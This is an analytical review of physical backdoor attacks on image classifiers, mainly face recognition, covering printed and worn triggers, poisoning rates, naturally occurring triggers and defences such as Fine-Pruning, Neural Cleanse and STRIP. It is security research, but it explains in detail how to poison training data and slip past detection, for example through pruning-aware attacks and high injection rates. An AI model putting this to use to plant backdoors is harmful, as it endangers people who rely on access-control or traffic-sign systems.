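The ordinary attack failed in the complex scene even though its poisoned samples were photographs of real objects. Training on photographs of a physical trigger is therefore not enough if they all show it under similar conditions. With 50 poisoned samples, or 0.5% of the training set, the ordinary attack on one target succeeded in only 15% of the complex photographs, compared with 90% when the program altered the samples during training. Adding more samples of the same kind still left the ordinary attack with a low success rate.

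Xue and colleagues do not specify the distances, angles or light levels in the complex scene, so the results can't show which condition lowered the success rate or which of the five alterations restored it. The angle alteration only roughly imitates a change in viewing angle, since turning a flat photograph makes the face narrower but doesn't reveal the side of the head. Each setting has 20 photographs, so one photograph changes a success rate by five percentage points. The five repetitions may also have used the same 20 photographs, in which case they vary the target but not the conditions.

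Xue and colleagues criticise the study by Wenger and colleagues for testing only ideal conditions, with the wearer facing the camera at a suitable distance. This criticism is only partly fair, because *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), a retitled version of the same study, describes photographs taken indoors and outdoors against various backgrounds.

### A printed trigger beside the face

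Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, took the already backdoored VGG-Face network that Liu and colleagues had published with the Trojaning attack and altered its square trigger in many ways before adding it to pictures. The unaltered trigger worked on 89% of 2,622 faces of people the network was trained to recognize and on nearly 100% of 1,000 faces of other people.

Moving the trigger or covering part of it weakened the attack most. Shrinking the trigger weakened the attack much more than enlarging it, which is a problem for an attacker who stands far from the camera and so appears smaller in the image. Changing the trigger's sharpness had almost no effect, while higher contrast or opacity helped the attack. Saving the image as a compressed JPEG usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point.

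Not every shift lowered the success rate, and moving the square towards the centre of the picture raised it. Moving the trigger to the centre did not help on a second backdoored network, which estimated people's ages, so the effect is probably peculiar to the first network or its trigger.

Pasquini and Böhme call the attack "somewhat robust", because changes too slight for a person to see never brought its success rate below 50%. This is hard to compare with the result of Li and colleagues, which seems less favourable to the attacker, because the pictures differ greatly in size. A shift of 2 or 3 pixels in a picture 32 pixels wide corresponds to 14 to 21 pixels in one 224 pixels wide, a shift anyone could see. Liu and colleagues had also computed their trigger to excite the network strongly, so it may withstand more change than a plain square.

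For the physical test, Pasquini and Böhme printed the trigger, mounted it on a rigid board with a handle and asked eight volunteers to hold it next to their faces in front of a webcam. The lighting and surroundings varied. A red frame on the screen showed where to hold the board, and the program took a picture when the board matched the frame. The program also pasted a digital trigger into a plain picture of the same person, matching the position, size and angle of the printed one.

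The printed and digital triggers had similar success rates under the same changes, though the network was usually less confident about the printed ones. The camera therefore had little effect on the success rate as long as the trigger was in the right place. But the volunteers could see themselves on the screen and correct the trigger's position, which an attacker at a door usually can't do. The network also hadn't been trained on their faces, and the digital tests had shown that such people are easier to misidentify.

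The network also had a weakness that can make a trigger look more reliable than it is. In some pictures the face was so small that the square did not touch it. The backdoored network misidentified 32% of these people as the target even without the trigger, compared with 3% to 6% when the face was larger. The network without a backdoor never made this mistake, but it recognised only 54% of the small faces. The retraining seems to have made the network output the target's name when it was uncertain.

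The age network was worse, giving the target answer for at least 40% of pictures even when the trigger was completely covered. A physical test should therefore include photographs without the trigger, taken from the same distance and in the same light, because some apparent successes may be ordinary mistakes that happen to match the target.

### How static were the triggers of 2017?

Li and colleagues call their ordinary attack BadNets, but it resembles only the digit experiments in the original BadNets paper. In that paper's road-sign experiment, the stickers varied in size and position with the signs, so the training set already contained much of the variation that Li and colleagues later added on purpose. Their finding that a 3-by-3 square fails as a trigger when it moves by 3 pixels is therefore little evidence of whether a sticky note on a stop sign would fail.

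This makes the success with the real Post-it note less surprising. The uniform colour of the pasted stickers is probably a small problem, since a bold trigger still worked well in the later tests when colour and brightness changed. The viewing angle is a larger problem, because the pasted stickers always faced the camera squarely, and neither Gu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how well the attack worked on a real sign seen from different angles.

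Li and colleagues found that random noise was among the changes least likely to stop the trigger from working. This is another reason to discount the perfect score that Chen and colleagues reported for noisy copies of a single photograph.

Their test with real glasses used more varied poisoned samples, some of which were real photographs. But the test photographs probably matched those photographs in distance and lighting, much as in the simple scene of Xue and colleagues, where ordinary training also worked well. The drop to between 5% and 11% in the complex scene suggests that the glasses could fail at a real door, though the drop may be larger or smaller with a different network.

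An insider could prepare for this without controlling the training by adding scaled, rotated and darkened copies of his photographs to the training data. This would put more poisoned samples under the target's name, which would make them easier to find.

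## Seven everyday objects tested as triggers

The 2017 papers reported at most 50 photographs of real triggers. Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers to test whether ordinary objects work as triggers in unedited images. They presented the work at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021 as *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*.

The volunteers wear no trigger in 535 of the photographs. In the other 2,670 they wear one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, a piece of white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. That comes to about 38 photographs of each volunteer with each object. The researchers took the photographs with one Samsung Galaxy S9 phone and varied the settings and backgrounds.

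The attacker in this study resembles Chen and colleagues' insider, but he can also photograph everyone the system recognises while they wear the trigger, which would require a lot of cooperation from his colleagues.

The victim starts with a network that already recognises faces, gives it a new last layer for the ten volunteers and retrains the last two layers. Wenger and colleagues tried three common designs: VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet. During training, they flipped the pictures, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their width or height. These routine changes help the attacker because the trigger moves with the face, which keeps the network from depending on one fixed trigger position, a dependence Li and colleagues found in networks trained with a static square.

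The table gives the results at an injection rate of 25%. Each figure is an average over ten runs, with a different volunteer as the target each time.

| Object | VGG16: success | VGG16: clean accuracy | ResNet50: success | ResNet50: clean accuracy | DenseNet: success | DenseNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 10% | 100% | 10% | 99% | 10% | 100% |
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 98% | 90% | 96% | 90% |
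| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| White tape | 98% | 98% | 95% | 97% | 81% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 92% | 58% | 89% | 85% | 63% |

The 10% in the first row is the floor to expect with ten people if the target's own pictures count towards the success rate.

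Wenger and colleagues write that every object except the earrings succeeded more than 90% of the time, with a negligible effect on clean accuracy. Both statements hold for VGG16, but on DenseNet the white tape succeeded only 81% of the time, and the dots lowered clean accuracy by nine or ten points on ResNet50 and DenseNet. The clean test set has about 107 photographs, so ten points is roughly 11 extra mistakes, which a company might well notice if its door system had been almost perfect.

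The learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the network) that worked for the clean photographs also worked for planting the backdoor, whereas some of Gu and colleagues' digit networks had needed carefully chosen settings.

### Why the earrings failed

Adding more poisoned photographs did not make the earrings work well as a trigger. At an injection rate of 40%, VGG16 classified 80% of the people wearing them as the target, and its clean accuracy had dropped to 75%. The tattoos were about as small and worked well, so size doesn't explain the earrings' poor results.

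Wenger and colleagues looked for the cause with class activation maps, which show which parts of a picture contribute most to an answer. In the standard version, the value for class $c$ at position $(u, v)$ is

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, A_k(u,v),$$

where $A_k(u,v)$ is the response of the $k$-th filter in the last convolutional layer at that position, and $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that connects the filter's average response to the class. In the network with the earring backdoor, the map highlighted the features of the face whether or not the person wore earrings. Networks without a backdoor produced similar maps.

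A map of this kind shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but it can't separate the effect of the earrings' position from that of their appearance. To separate them, the researchers digitally moved the earrings to different distances and angles from the centre of the face and trained three new networks for each position. The attack succeeded less often as the earrings moved further out. The researchers also tested the reverse by moving the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck. The next table shows the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

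| Network | Object | On the face | Off the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Earrings | 99% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| VGG16 | Bandana | 98% (100%) | 72% (93%) |
| VGG16 | Sunglasses | 99% (100%) | 81% (90%) |
| ResNet50 | Earrings | 98% (85%) | 58% (88%) |
| ResNet50 | Bandana | 99% (100%) | 88% (66%) |
| ResNet50 | Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 73% (78%) |
| DenseNet | Earrings | 100% (93%) | 86% (63%) |
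| DenseNet | Bandana | 98% (94%) | 95% (64%) |
| DenseNet | Sunglasses | 95% (98%) | 100% (82%) |

On VGG16, an earring placed in the middle of the face works as well as sunglasses, and sunglasses lose much of their effect when moved to the neck. Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail when they are off the face, whatever the object.

The DenseNet figures do not fit that conclusion so well. With the sunglasses on the neck, the attack succeeded every time, but clean accuracy fell. According to Wenger and colleagues, accuracy falls because a network that can barely detect a trigger, such as the earrings, reduces its loss by linking the target's name to features of the faces in the poisoned photographs. It then gives the target's name to clean photographs with similar features, and the researchers' chart of the errors shows that most of the misclassified clean photographs were given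 that name.

Some of the apparent successes with triggers off the face may therefore be the same mistake, but not all of them are. A DenseNet network with 82% clean accuracy can label at most about 28% of clean photographs as the target: the 10% that show the target and the 18% it gets wrong. It labeled every photograph with sunglasses on the neck as the target, so it must have been responding to the sunglasses. An attacker who doesn't mind damaging the system could still use such a trigger.

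Triggers at the centre of the face may also have worked better because of how these networks were trained. Only the last two layers were trained on the poisoned photographs. The earlier layers had been trained to tell people apart, for which ears and necks are of little use, so they may pass on little information about an earring. Raj and colleagues had success with hats and bow ties, which suggests that objects at the edge of the face can work in other networks, although theirs were only edited into the pictures.

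### Attackers with less control

In the main experiment, the attacker can poison photographs of everyone in the system. Wenger and colleagues also considered an attacker who supplies only part of the data, as a crowdworker might. They combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures from the PubFig dataset and chose the target from the public figures. The attacker supplied the volunteers' photographs, poisoned a quarter of them, and had no control over the public figures' photographs.

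The sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time, the filled-in tattoo 99%, the bandana 98% and the outlined tattoo 97%. The dots fell to 85%, varying a good deal between targets, and the white tape to 68%. The researchers left out the earrings. They don't give the poisoned share of the whole training set, but it must have been well below 25%. In a smaller test with up to 500 people, the sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%, but the victim retrained the last five layers in that test.

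An attacker may not be able to persuade people to pose in sunglasses, so the researchers tested whether edited photographs would work instead. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto the clean photographs. At injection rates up to 40%, networks trained on these edited photographs responded to people wearing the real objects about as often as to pasted ones.

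This is much better evidence than Gu and colleagues' single photograph that a backdoor planted with edited photographs can respond to a real object. Differences in method may explain why Chen and colleagues needed real photographs as well as edited ones. Chen and colleagues pasted the glasses faintly and tested them on a person the network had never seen, while Wenger and colleagues pasted the objects at full strength and tested them on the same ten volunteers. Wenger and colleagues used only two objects, both large and both on the face, so the result may not extend to a strip of tape. Tests on object detectors have produced contrary findings.

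Later attacks extended the shortcut. For *DETOUR*, the researchers photographed a mug from several viewpoints and pasted it into training pictures in different positions and sizes. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) uses generative image-editing models to add the trigger object automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to pose photographs or cut out the object.

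### Blurred faces and an emoji sticker

Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added random noise to imitate a poor camera or heavy compression. They left the training photographs unchanged. With the sunglasses and the bandana, the attack success rate stayed high even when the damage visibly lowered clean accuracy. With some of the smaller objects, attack success and clean accuracy fell together as the pictures got worse.

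Confirming this apparent advantage for the attacker requires knowing how often the networks gave the target's name for blurred faces without a trigger. The graphs show only how often the networks misidentified those faces. Pasquini and Böhme found a backdoored network that tended to give the target's name when a face was too small to recognise. If Wenger and colleagues' networks did the same with blurred faces, the success rate would stay high whether or not the sunglasses were still recognisable.

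The researchers also tested a yellow smiley sticker as a trigger on objects. They took 120 pictures from ImageNet for each of nine classes, including backpacks, mugs, laptops and tennis balls. Then they put the sticker on nearby objects of the same kinds and took 40 photographs per class. Once the injection rate exceeded 5%, the attack success rate and clean accuracy both settled at around 90%.

This is the closest of their experiments to the sticky note on the stop sign, but it is flawed because all the clean pictures came from ImageNet and all the pictures with the sticker came from the researchers' own surroundings. A network could reduce its loss by learning to recognise their desks, lighting or camera, and then score well on the test photographs without detecting the sticker. Photographs of the same objects without the sticker would have shown whether this happened, but the paper doesn't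 report any. This explanation is much less likely for the face experiment, because its clean and poisoned photographs came from the same phone and the same people.

### How far the face results reach

Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to poison 15–25% of the training data. That share is 300 to 500 times as large as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which reached about 90% with 57 edited pictures, or 0.05% of the pictures in a round of training. The number of poisoned pictures differs much less, because Wenger and colleagues' training set had only about 428 clean photographs. An injection rate of 15% takes about 76 poisoned photographs, and 25% takes about 143.

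The high percentage therefore reflects the size of the dataset more than the difficulty of using real objects. It still affects the attacker's chance of being caught. Each volunteer had about 43 clean photographs in the training set. If 76 poisoned ones were added, nearly two thirds of the pictures under the target's name would show the trigger, and with 143 it would be more than three quarters. The share for Chen and colleagues' 57 samples was about 11%.

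The test photographs are also similar to the training photographs. For each object, the researchers drew the poisoned photographs at random and used the rest for testing. At an injection rate of 25%, the network trained on an average of 14 photographs of each volunteer with the object and was tested on about 24 more photographs of that volunteer with the same object, taken with the same phone.

Some of this overlap fits the scenario. An insider can photograph himself in his own sunglasses and wear the same pair at the door, so the trigger only has to work with that pair. But he couldn't be sure that it would work for an accomplice, because the experiment tested only people who already appeared with the trigger in the training photographs. Chen and colleagues had left out one friend at a time, and Wenger and colleagues had enough photographs to do the same with their volunteers but didn't.

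The supplement to *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* describes a test under partly changed conditions. The researchers filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new place with an iPhone 11, and a face-detection program cropped the faces from the video. The attack succeeded on 95% of these pictures. The phone, background and cropping were new to the network, but the people and the bandana weren't. The researchers call these experiments small and don't say how many people they filmed.

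The largest remaining gap in these tests is the limited range of distances and angles. Wenger and colleagues describe their pictures as mostly well-lit headshots taken from directly in front. The 98% and 100% figures in the first table are therefore comparable with Xue and colleagues' results in a simple scene, not with those in the complex scene, where ordinary training mostly failed.

Within those limits, the study shows that several cheap objects, some of them small, can activate a backdoor in face-recognition networks across hundreds of unedited photographs. The 2017 papers had left this question open. The study also found that four defences designed for digital triggers mostly missed these backdoors.

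### Triggers already in public photographs

Few researchers have repeated an experiment of this kind, partly because collecting the photographs alone took months. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to avoid taking new photographs. Large public datasets already contain many pictures of two objects together. If somebody relabels every picture of a table with a pencil on it from "table" to "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger.

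A suitable trigger has to appear often, and together with many other kinds of object. To find one, the researchers turned a dataset into a network of points and lines. Each class of object is a point. A line joins two classes if they appear together in at least 15 pictures, and the number of shared pictures is the line's weight. The best triggers should be the points that are most central in this network. One of the four measures of centrality that the researchers tried is called betweenness:

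$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i \neq k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}},$$

where $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest routes from class $j$ to class $k$, and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those routes that pass through class $i$.

The next step is to choose which classes to poison. Suppose jeans are the trigger, and guitars and scarves both appear in many pictures with jeans. If guitars and scarves also often appear together, the relabelled guitar pictures will contain many scarves, and the network may link scarves with the target label. The program therefore looks for a large group of classes that all appear with the trigger but seldom with one another, called an independent set. Finding the largest one is intractable in general, so the program finds a good approximation.

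The researchers kept only triggers with at least five such classes, each with at least 200 clean pictures and 50 that contain the trigger. In ImageNet, the triggers they found included jeans, chain-link fences and doormats. In Open Images, a public collection with human-checked labels for every object in a picture, they found wheels, jeans and chairs.

Networks trained on the correct labels never gave the target label for pictures with the trigger. The backdoor appears only after somebody changes the labels.

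At an injection rate of 20%, the three leading triggers from Open Images had an average success rate of 68%, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. Without the independent-set step, the success rate was 63% and clean accuracy was 58%. On ImageNet, the step raised clean accuracy from 59% to 70% but lowered the success rate from 71% to 58%. It therefore seems to improve clean accuracy more reliably than the success rate.

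These success rates are well below those of the bandana or the sunglasses, but the test is harder and more useful because the pictures were taken by many people with many cameras, and the jeans vary. The network has to recognise jeans in general, at any size and angle. Some of the gap also comes from the classification task itself, since even the networks without a backdoor misclassified about one clean picture in five.

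### Setting off the backdoor by accident

A trigger as common as jeans is a problem for the attacker because it can appear in the customer's own test pictures. If one test picture in ten showed somebody in jeans, a backdoor that worked 68% of the time could lower accuracy by almost seven percentage points. The customer would have reason to look at the errors, and would find the same wrong label on all of them.

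Jeans would also weaken the backdoor during training. Wenger and colleagues built their clean training sets from pictures without the trigger, but an insider who can only add files can't remove the correctly labeled pictures of guitarists in jeans, each of which trains the network to ignore the jeans. He would have to relabel them, which requires control over labels other people have assigned. The researchers did exclude triggers such as hands, eyes and people because these appear in pictures by accident, but chairs and wheels are also common.

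Accessories other than the intended trigger can also activate a backdoor. In the 2021 study, volunteers wore 26 other accessories, including hats, headbands, scarves and masks. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. They activated the sunglasses backdoor only 20% of the time on average, largely because three volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs.

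The attacker can imitate that effect on purpose. When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, accidental activations became much rarer, though they did not stop. But the insider then has to take more photographs, slip more files into the dataset, and guess which accessories people will wear to work. The researchers advise choosing an object unusual enough that nobody else will wear it but ordinary enough to pass without comment, though these aims conflict.

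An attacker who leaves a trigger object in a public place has little control over when it takes effect. *FIGhost* (2025), which proposes fluorescent ink as a trigger for traffic signs, argues that a physical trigger affects every target once it is in place and that someone has to come back to remove it. Until it was removed, a sticker meant for one car would mislead every other car with the same backdoor, and each mistake could lead someone to the cause.

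In the most extreme case, *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used facial expressions as triggers, because a border official can ask a traveller to take off her glasses but will rarely tell her how to position her eyebrows. The researchers trained networks to recognise ten celebrities from photographs and tested a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. The smile succeeded 70% of the time with a poisoned share of 33%, and 90% of the time with a share of 50%. With the same increase, the open mouth rose from 30% to 80%, while narrowed eyes fell from 70% to 60%. Each rate is based on ten test photographs, so a change of ten points is a single picture. The researchers also edited photographs with the ageing, make-up and smile filters of a phone app, FaceApp, and these triggers succeeded on 68% to 95% of pictures when 15% of the training data was poisoned.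 The attack relies on clean training pictures with expressionless faces, and at a real border the system would give the target's name to anyone it had been trained to recognise who happened to smile.

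## Defences that look for a small fixed patch

The four defences that mostly missed the real objects Wenger and colleagues used as triggers date from 2018 and 2019, when researchers tested almost entirely with triggers edited into image files. A fifth defence, Fine-Pruning, also dates from 2018. Each relies on some difference between a backdoored network and a clean one, or between a poisoned picture and a clean one. Those differences tend to be largest when the trigger is a small, bold pattern that always looks the same.

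| Defence | What the defender examines | What has to be true of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | A finished network | It activates neurons that clean pictures leave inactive |
| Activation Clustering | The training data | Pictures with the trigger form a separate group inside the network |
| Spectral Signatures | The training data | Pictures with the trigger lie far from the average for their label |
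| Neural Cleanse | A finished network | It is much smaller than the change an honest network would need |
| STRIP | Each picture that arrives for classification | It still works with another picture blended over it |

### Cutting out inactive neurons

*Fine-Pruning* is by Liu and colleagues at New York University, a different group from the one behind the Trojaning attack. It starts from the backdoor neurons in *BadNets*. If some neurons respond to the trigger and little else, they should be inactive on clean pictures, so a customer may be able to find them without knowing the trigger.

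The customer runs her own clean pictures through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. She then removes the neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measures accuracy after each removal. She stops when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, about 4% in the experiments. Finally, she fine-tunes the network, training it a little further on clean pictures.

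The first neurons the customer prunes respond to neither clean pictures nor the trigger, so removing them changes nothing. She then prunes the backdoor neurons, and the attack success rate drops sharply while clean accuracy holds. After that, she starts to remove neurons that the ordinary task needs. In the three attacks that Liu and colleagues tested, the attack success rate dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. The customer can't observe this drop because she doesn't have the trigger, so she has to keep pruning until clean accuracy falls.

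Fine-tuning alone may leave the backdoor in place. A neuron in this layer computes $a = \max(0,\, w \cdot h + b)$, and training changes its weights $w$ according to the derivative

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } w \cdot h + b > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } w \cdot h + b < 0. \end{cases}$$

If a backdoor neuron is inactive on every clean picture, the derivative is always zero and fine-tuning never changes its weights.

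An attacker who expects pruning can prepare for it. In Liu and colleagues' version of this attack, he trains a clean network, removes its inactive neurons and plants the backdoor in the neurons that remain. He then puts the removed neurons back with lower biases, so that they stay inactive. A customer who prunes this network removes those inactive neurons first. On the face network, pruning weakened the backdoor only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. But the backdoor shares its neurons with the ordinary task, so fine-tuning on clean pictures changes those neurons.

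The table shows the success rates of the two image attacks. The group reproduced Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack, with glasses edited into the pictures. The sticky-note attack gives road signs a random wrong label.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses, prepared for pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Sticky note | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
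| Sticky note, prepared for pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning removed the sunglasses backdoor completely and left clean accuracy at 97.8%. Fine-tuning alone did just as well, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the backdoor uses neurons that stay inactive on clean images. If no clean face had activated those neurons, fine-tuning should have left them unchanged. Ordinary faces probably activate them a little, since shadows around the eyes, dark eyebrows and other people's glasses all resemble the trigger. Clean road signs have fewer features that resemble a yellow square, and fine-tuning alone barely helped against that trigger.

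The 28.8% for the sticky note overstates what remains of the backdoor. For this attack, Liu and colleagues define success as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on stickered signs}}{\text{accuracy on plain signs}}.$$

The network without a backdoor in *BadNets* scored 82.0% on stickered signs and 90.0% on plain ones, so the same formula gives a sticker a "success rate" of 9% even with no backdoor. Around a third of the remaining effect may therefore come from the sticker covering part of the sign.

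Fine-tuning took a few minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch can take days. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the defence will always work, because the attacker chooses the parameters from which fine-tuning starts and might find some from which it never removes the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the parameters before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, but it would also erase everything else the network had learned, so the customer would be training a new network.

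### Poisoned pictures as a separate group

Activation Clustering (Bryant Chen and colleagues, 2018) and Spectral Signatures (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) are meant for a victim who has the training data, such as a company with a dishonest insider. The company first trains a network on all the data, including the poisoned pictures, and then examines how that network represents the pictures under each label.

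A backdoored network labels both the target and a stranger in the trigger sunglasses as the target, but it should rely on the face in the first case and the glasses in the second. To detect this difference, Activation Clustering records the outputs of a late layer for every picture with a given label, reduces each set of outputs to a few numbers and sorts the pictures into two groups. If all the pictures are clean, the split is more or less arbitrary. If some are poisoned, they should form a distinct group, usually the smaller one.

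Spectral Signatures gives each picture a score. Let $h_i$ be the features of the $i$-th picture under a label, $\bar h$ their average, and $v$ the direction in which the features vary most. The score is

$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2.$$

If the trigger shifts the features of every poisoned picture in the same way, that shift may account for most of the variation, in which case $v$ will point along it. The company deletes the pictures with the highest scores and retrains the network.

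The method works only if poisoned pictures are a minority of those with the label. Suppose a label has 100 pictures, and the trigger shifts the features by 10 units along $v$. If 10 pictures are poisoned, the average is 1, so clean pictures score $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and poisoned ones score $(10-1)^2 = 81$. If 75 are poisoned, the average is 7.5, so clean pictures score about 56 and poisoned ones about 6, and the company would delete the target's real photographs.

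### The smallest mask

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, needs neither the poisoned data nor the trigger. It tries to reconstruct a trigger for each label and reports a backdoor if one of them is unusually small.

The program works with a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern $p$, which supplies the colours. Applied to a clean picture $x$, they produce

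$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p.$$

Where the mask is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a label $t$, the program then solves

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, t\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when adding the pattern makes the classifier label every clean picture as $t$. In the second, $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels it covers, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a large mask is penalised. The parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, so this resembles the search for an adversarial pattern, except that one pattern has to work on all pictures.

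If a network has no backdoor, a pattern that makes it classify every picture as class $t$ should have to cover much of each picture. With a backdoor, a much smaller pattern can be enough. If four bright pixels produce the target label, the program should find a mask of about that size for the target and much larger ones for the other labels.

To decide whether a mask is too small, Neural Cleanse compares it with the median mask. Let $L_t$ be the size of the mask for label $t$. Its score is

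$$\frac{\lvert L_t - \text{median} \rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the masks from their own median. The constant 1.4826 makes this comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A score above 2 on the small side raises the alarm.

Take an invented network with ten classes, whose masks have sizes of 20, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 102.5. The distances from it, in order of size, are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 82.5, so the MAD is 7.5. The first class then has a score of

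$$\frac{\lvert 20 - 102.5 \rvert}{1.4826 \times 7.5} = 7.4,$$

far above the limit.

If the trigger is instead about as large as a pair of sunglasses, the first mask has a size of 85 rather than 20. The median and the MAD stay the same, but the score falls to $17.5 / 11.1 = 1.6$ and the network passes. It would pass with any first mask larger than about 80, however reliably that mask produced the target label. The search can therefore reconstruct the trigger and the test still miss it, because the score only compares the mask's size with the sizes of the others.

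The program runs one optimisation for each label, or 1,283 for the face network that Chen and colleagues attacked. If a trigger works only on pictures of one particular person, the program has to run a separate optimisation for every pair of wearer and target, which makes more than 1.6 million for that network.

### Blending the trigger with other pictures

Like the flipping and shrinking defences, STRIP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines pictures as they arrive. It blends each new picture with several random clean ones and runs the blends through the network. The network usually gives no label high confidence when the blend combines two ordinary faces. If the new picture contains a strong trigger, the network gives the target label with high confidence whatever the other picture shows.

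The usual measure of indecision is entropy. With $N$ blends and a probability $p_{n,c}$ for class $c$ on the $n$-th blend, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{c} p_{n,c} \log_2 p_{n,c}.$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if the network is certain about every blend, and 2 if it divides its probability equally among four labels each time. The defender rejects pictures with unusually low entropy. The threshold is set using clean pictures, for instance so that it wrongly rejects one in twenty of them.

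### The defences meet real objects

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* ran the published code of all four defences except Fine-Pruning on its photographs, leaving out the earrings and keeping the injection rate at 25%. Yao, Zheng and Zhao worked on both this paper and Neural Cleanse, so they were partly testing their own method.

| Object | Neural Cleanse: backdoored networks flagged | Spectral Signatures: poisoned photographs found | Activation Clustering: poisoned photographs found | STRIP: photographs with the trigger found |
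|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

These were small face networks that told only ten people apart. The Neural Cleanse figures appear to come from ten networks per object, one for each target, so 60% is six networks and 10% is one. A scanner that caught a quarter of all backdoored networks would miss all ten about 6% of the time. With ten classes, the median and the MAD are also calculated from only ten masks.

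The sunglasses and the bandana fit the worked example, since both cover a large part of the face. The tattoos don't fit it, because Neural Cleanse missed all the networks with a tattoo backdoor even though the tattoos are about as small as the earrings. Wenger and colleagues report that the scores were often well below 2, but they don't explain why Neural Cleanse would miss a small trigger.

The reason may be that Neural Cleanse looks for one mask that works at the same place in every picture. A tattoo moves with the face, and the faces aren't all in exactly the same place in the photographs, so a fixed mask would have to be larger than the tattoo to cover the right part of each face. Nobody has tested this explanation on these networks, but if it is correct, the assumption that the trigger stays in a fixed place matters as much to the defence as the assumption that it is small.

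Wenger and colleagues attribute the poor performance of Activation Clustering to the use of real objects as triggers. They argue that glasses and scarves resemble things the network learned from clean pictures, so they activate many of the same neurons. As evidence, they report the correlation between neuron activations on clean and on triggered photographs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same neurons are strongly active on both, and 0 that there is no linear relation. In the last fully connected layer, the correlation ranges from 0.33 for the sunglasses to 0.74 for the filled-in tattoo.

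According to the caption, however, all these correlations come from a network with a sunglasses backdoor. If so, only the sunglasses were a trigger for that network, and the tattoos, dots, tape and bandana were harmless accessories. The correlation for the sunglasses is the lowest of the six, as the theory behind Activation Clustering would predict. The researchers also give no correlation for a digital trigger, so they have not shown that 0.33 is unusually high.

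The injection rate could also explain the result. Under the target's name, 143 photographs were poisoned and only about 43 were clean. A rule that treats the smaller group as suspicious would therefore flag the clean photographs, and Spectral Signatures would give them the highest scores, as in the example with 75 poisoned pictures. A digital trigger might also have escaped detection at this rate. The test didn't include one, so it can't separate the effect of using real objects from the effect of the high injection rate.

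Wenger and colleagues reported that Activation Clustering flagged 58% to 74% of clean pictures, which was higher than the share of poisoned pictures it caught for any trigger object. If a company had deleted everything the method flagged, the poisoned share of its training set would have risen from a quarter to about a third.

Spectral Signatures found between 41% and 45% of the poisoned photographs for every trigger object. The rates were similar even for a bandana and an outline tattoo, which suggests that they depended more on how many photographs the method was set to delete than on the trigger. When Wenger and colleagues deleted the flagged photographs and trained again, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points. This is unsurprising, because their other experiments had shown that an injection rate of 15% could be enough for the attack to succeed. Deleting 43% of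 the 143 poisoned photographs leaves about 82, an injection rate of at least 16%.

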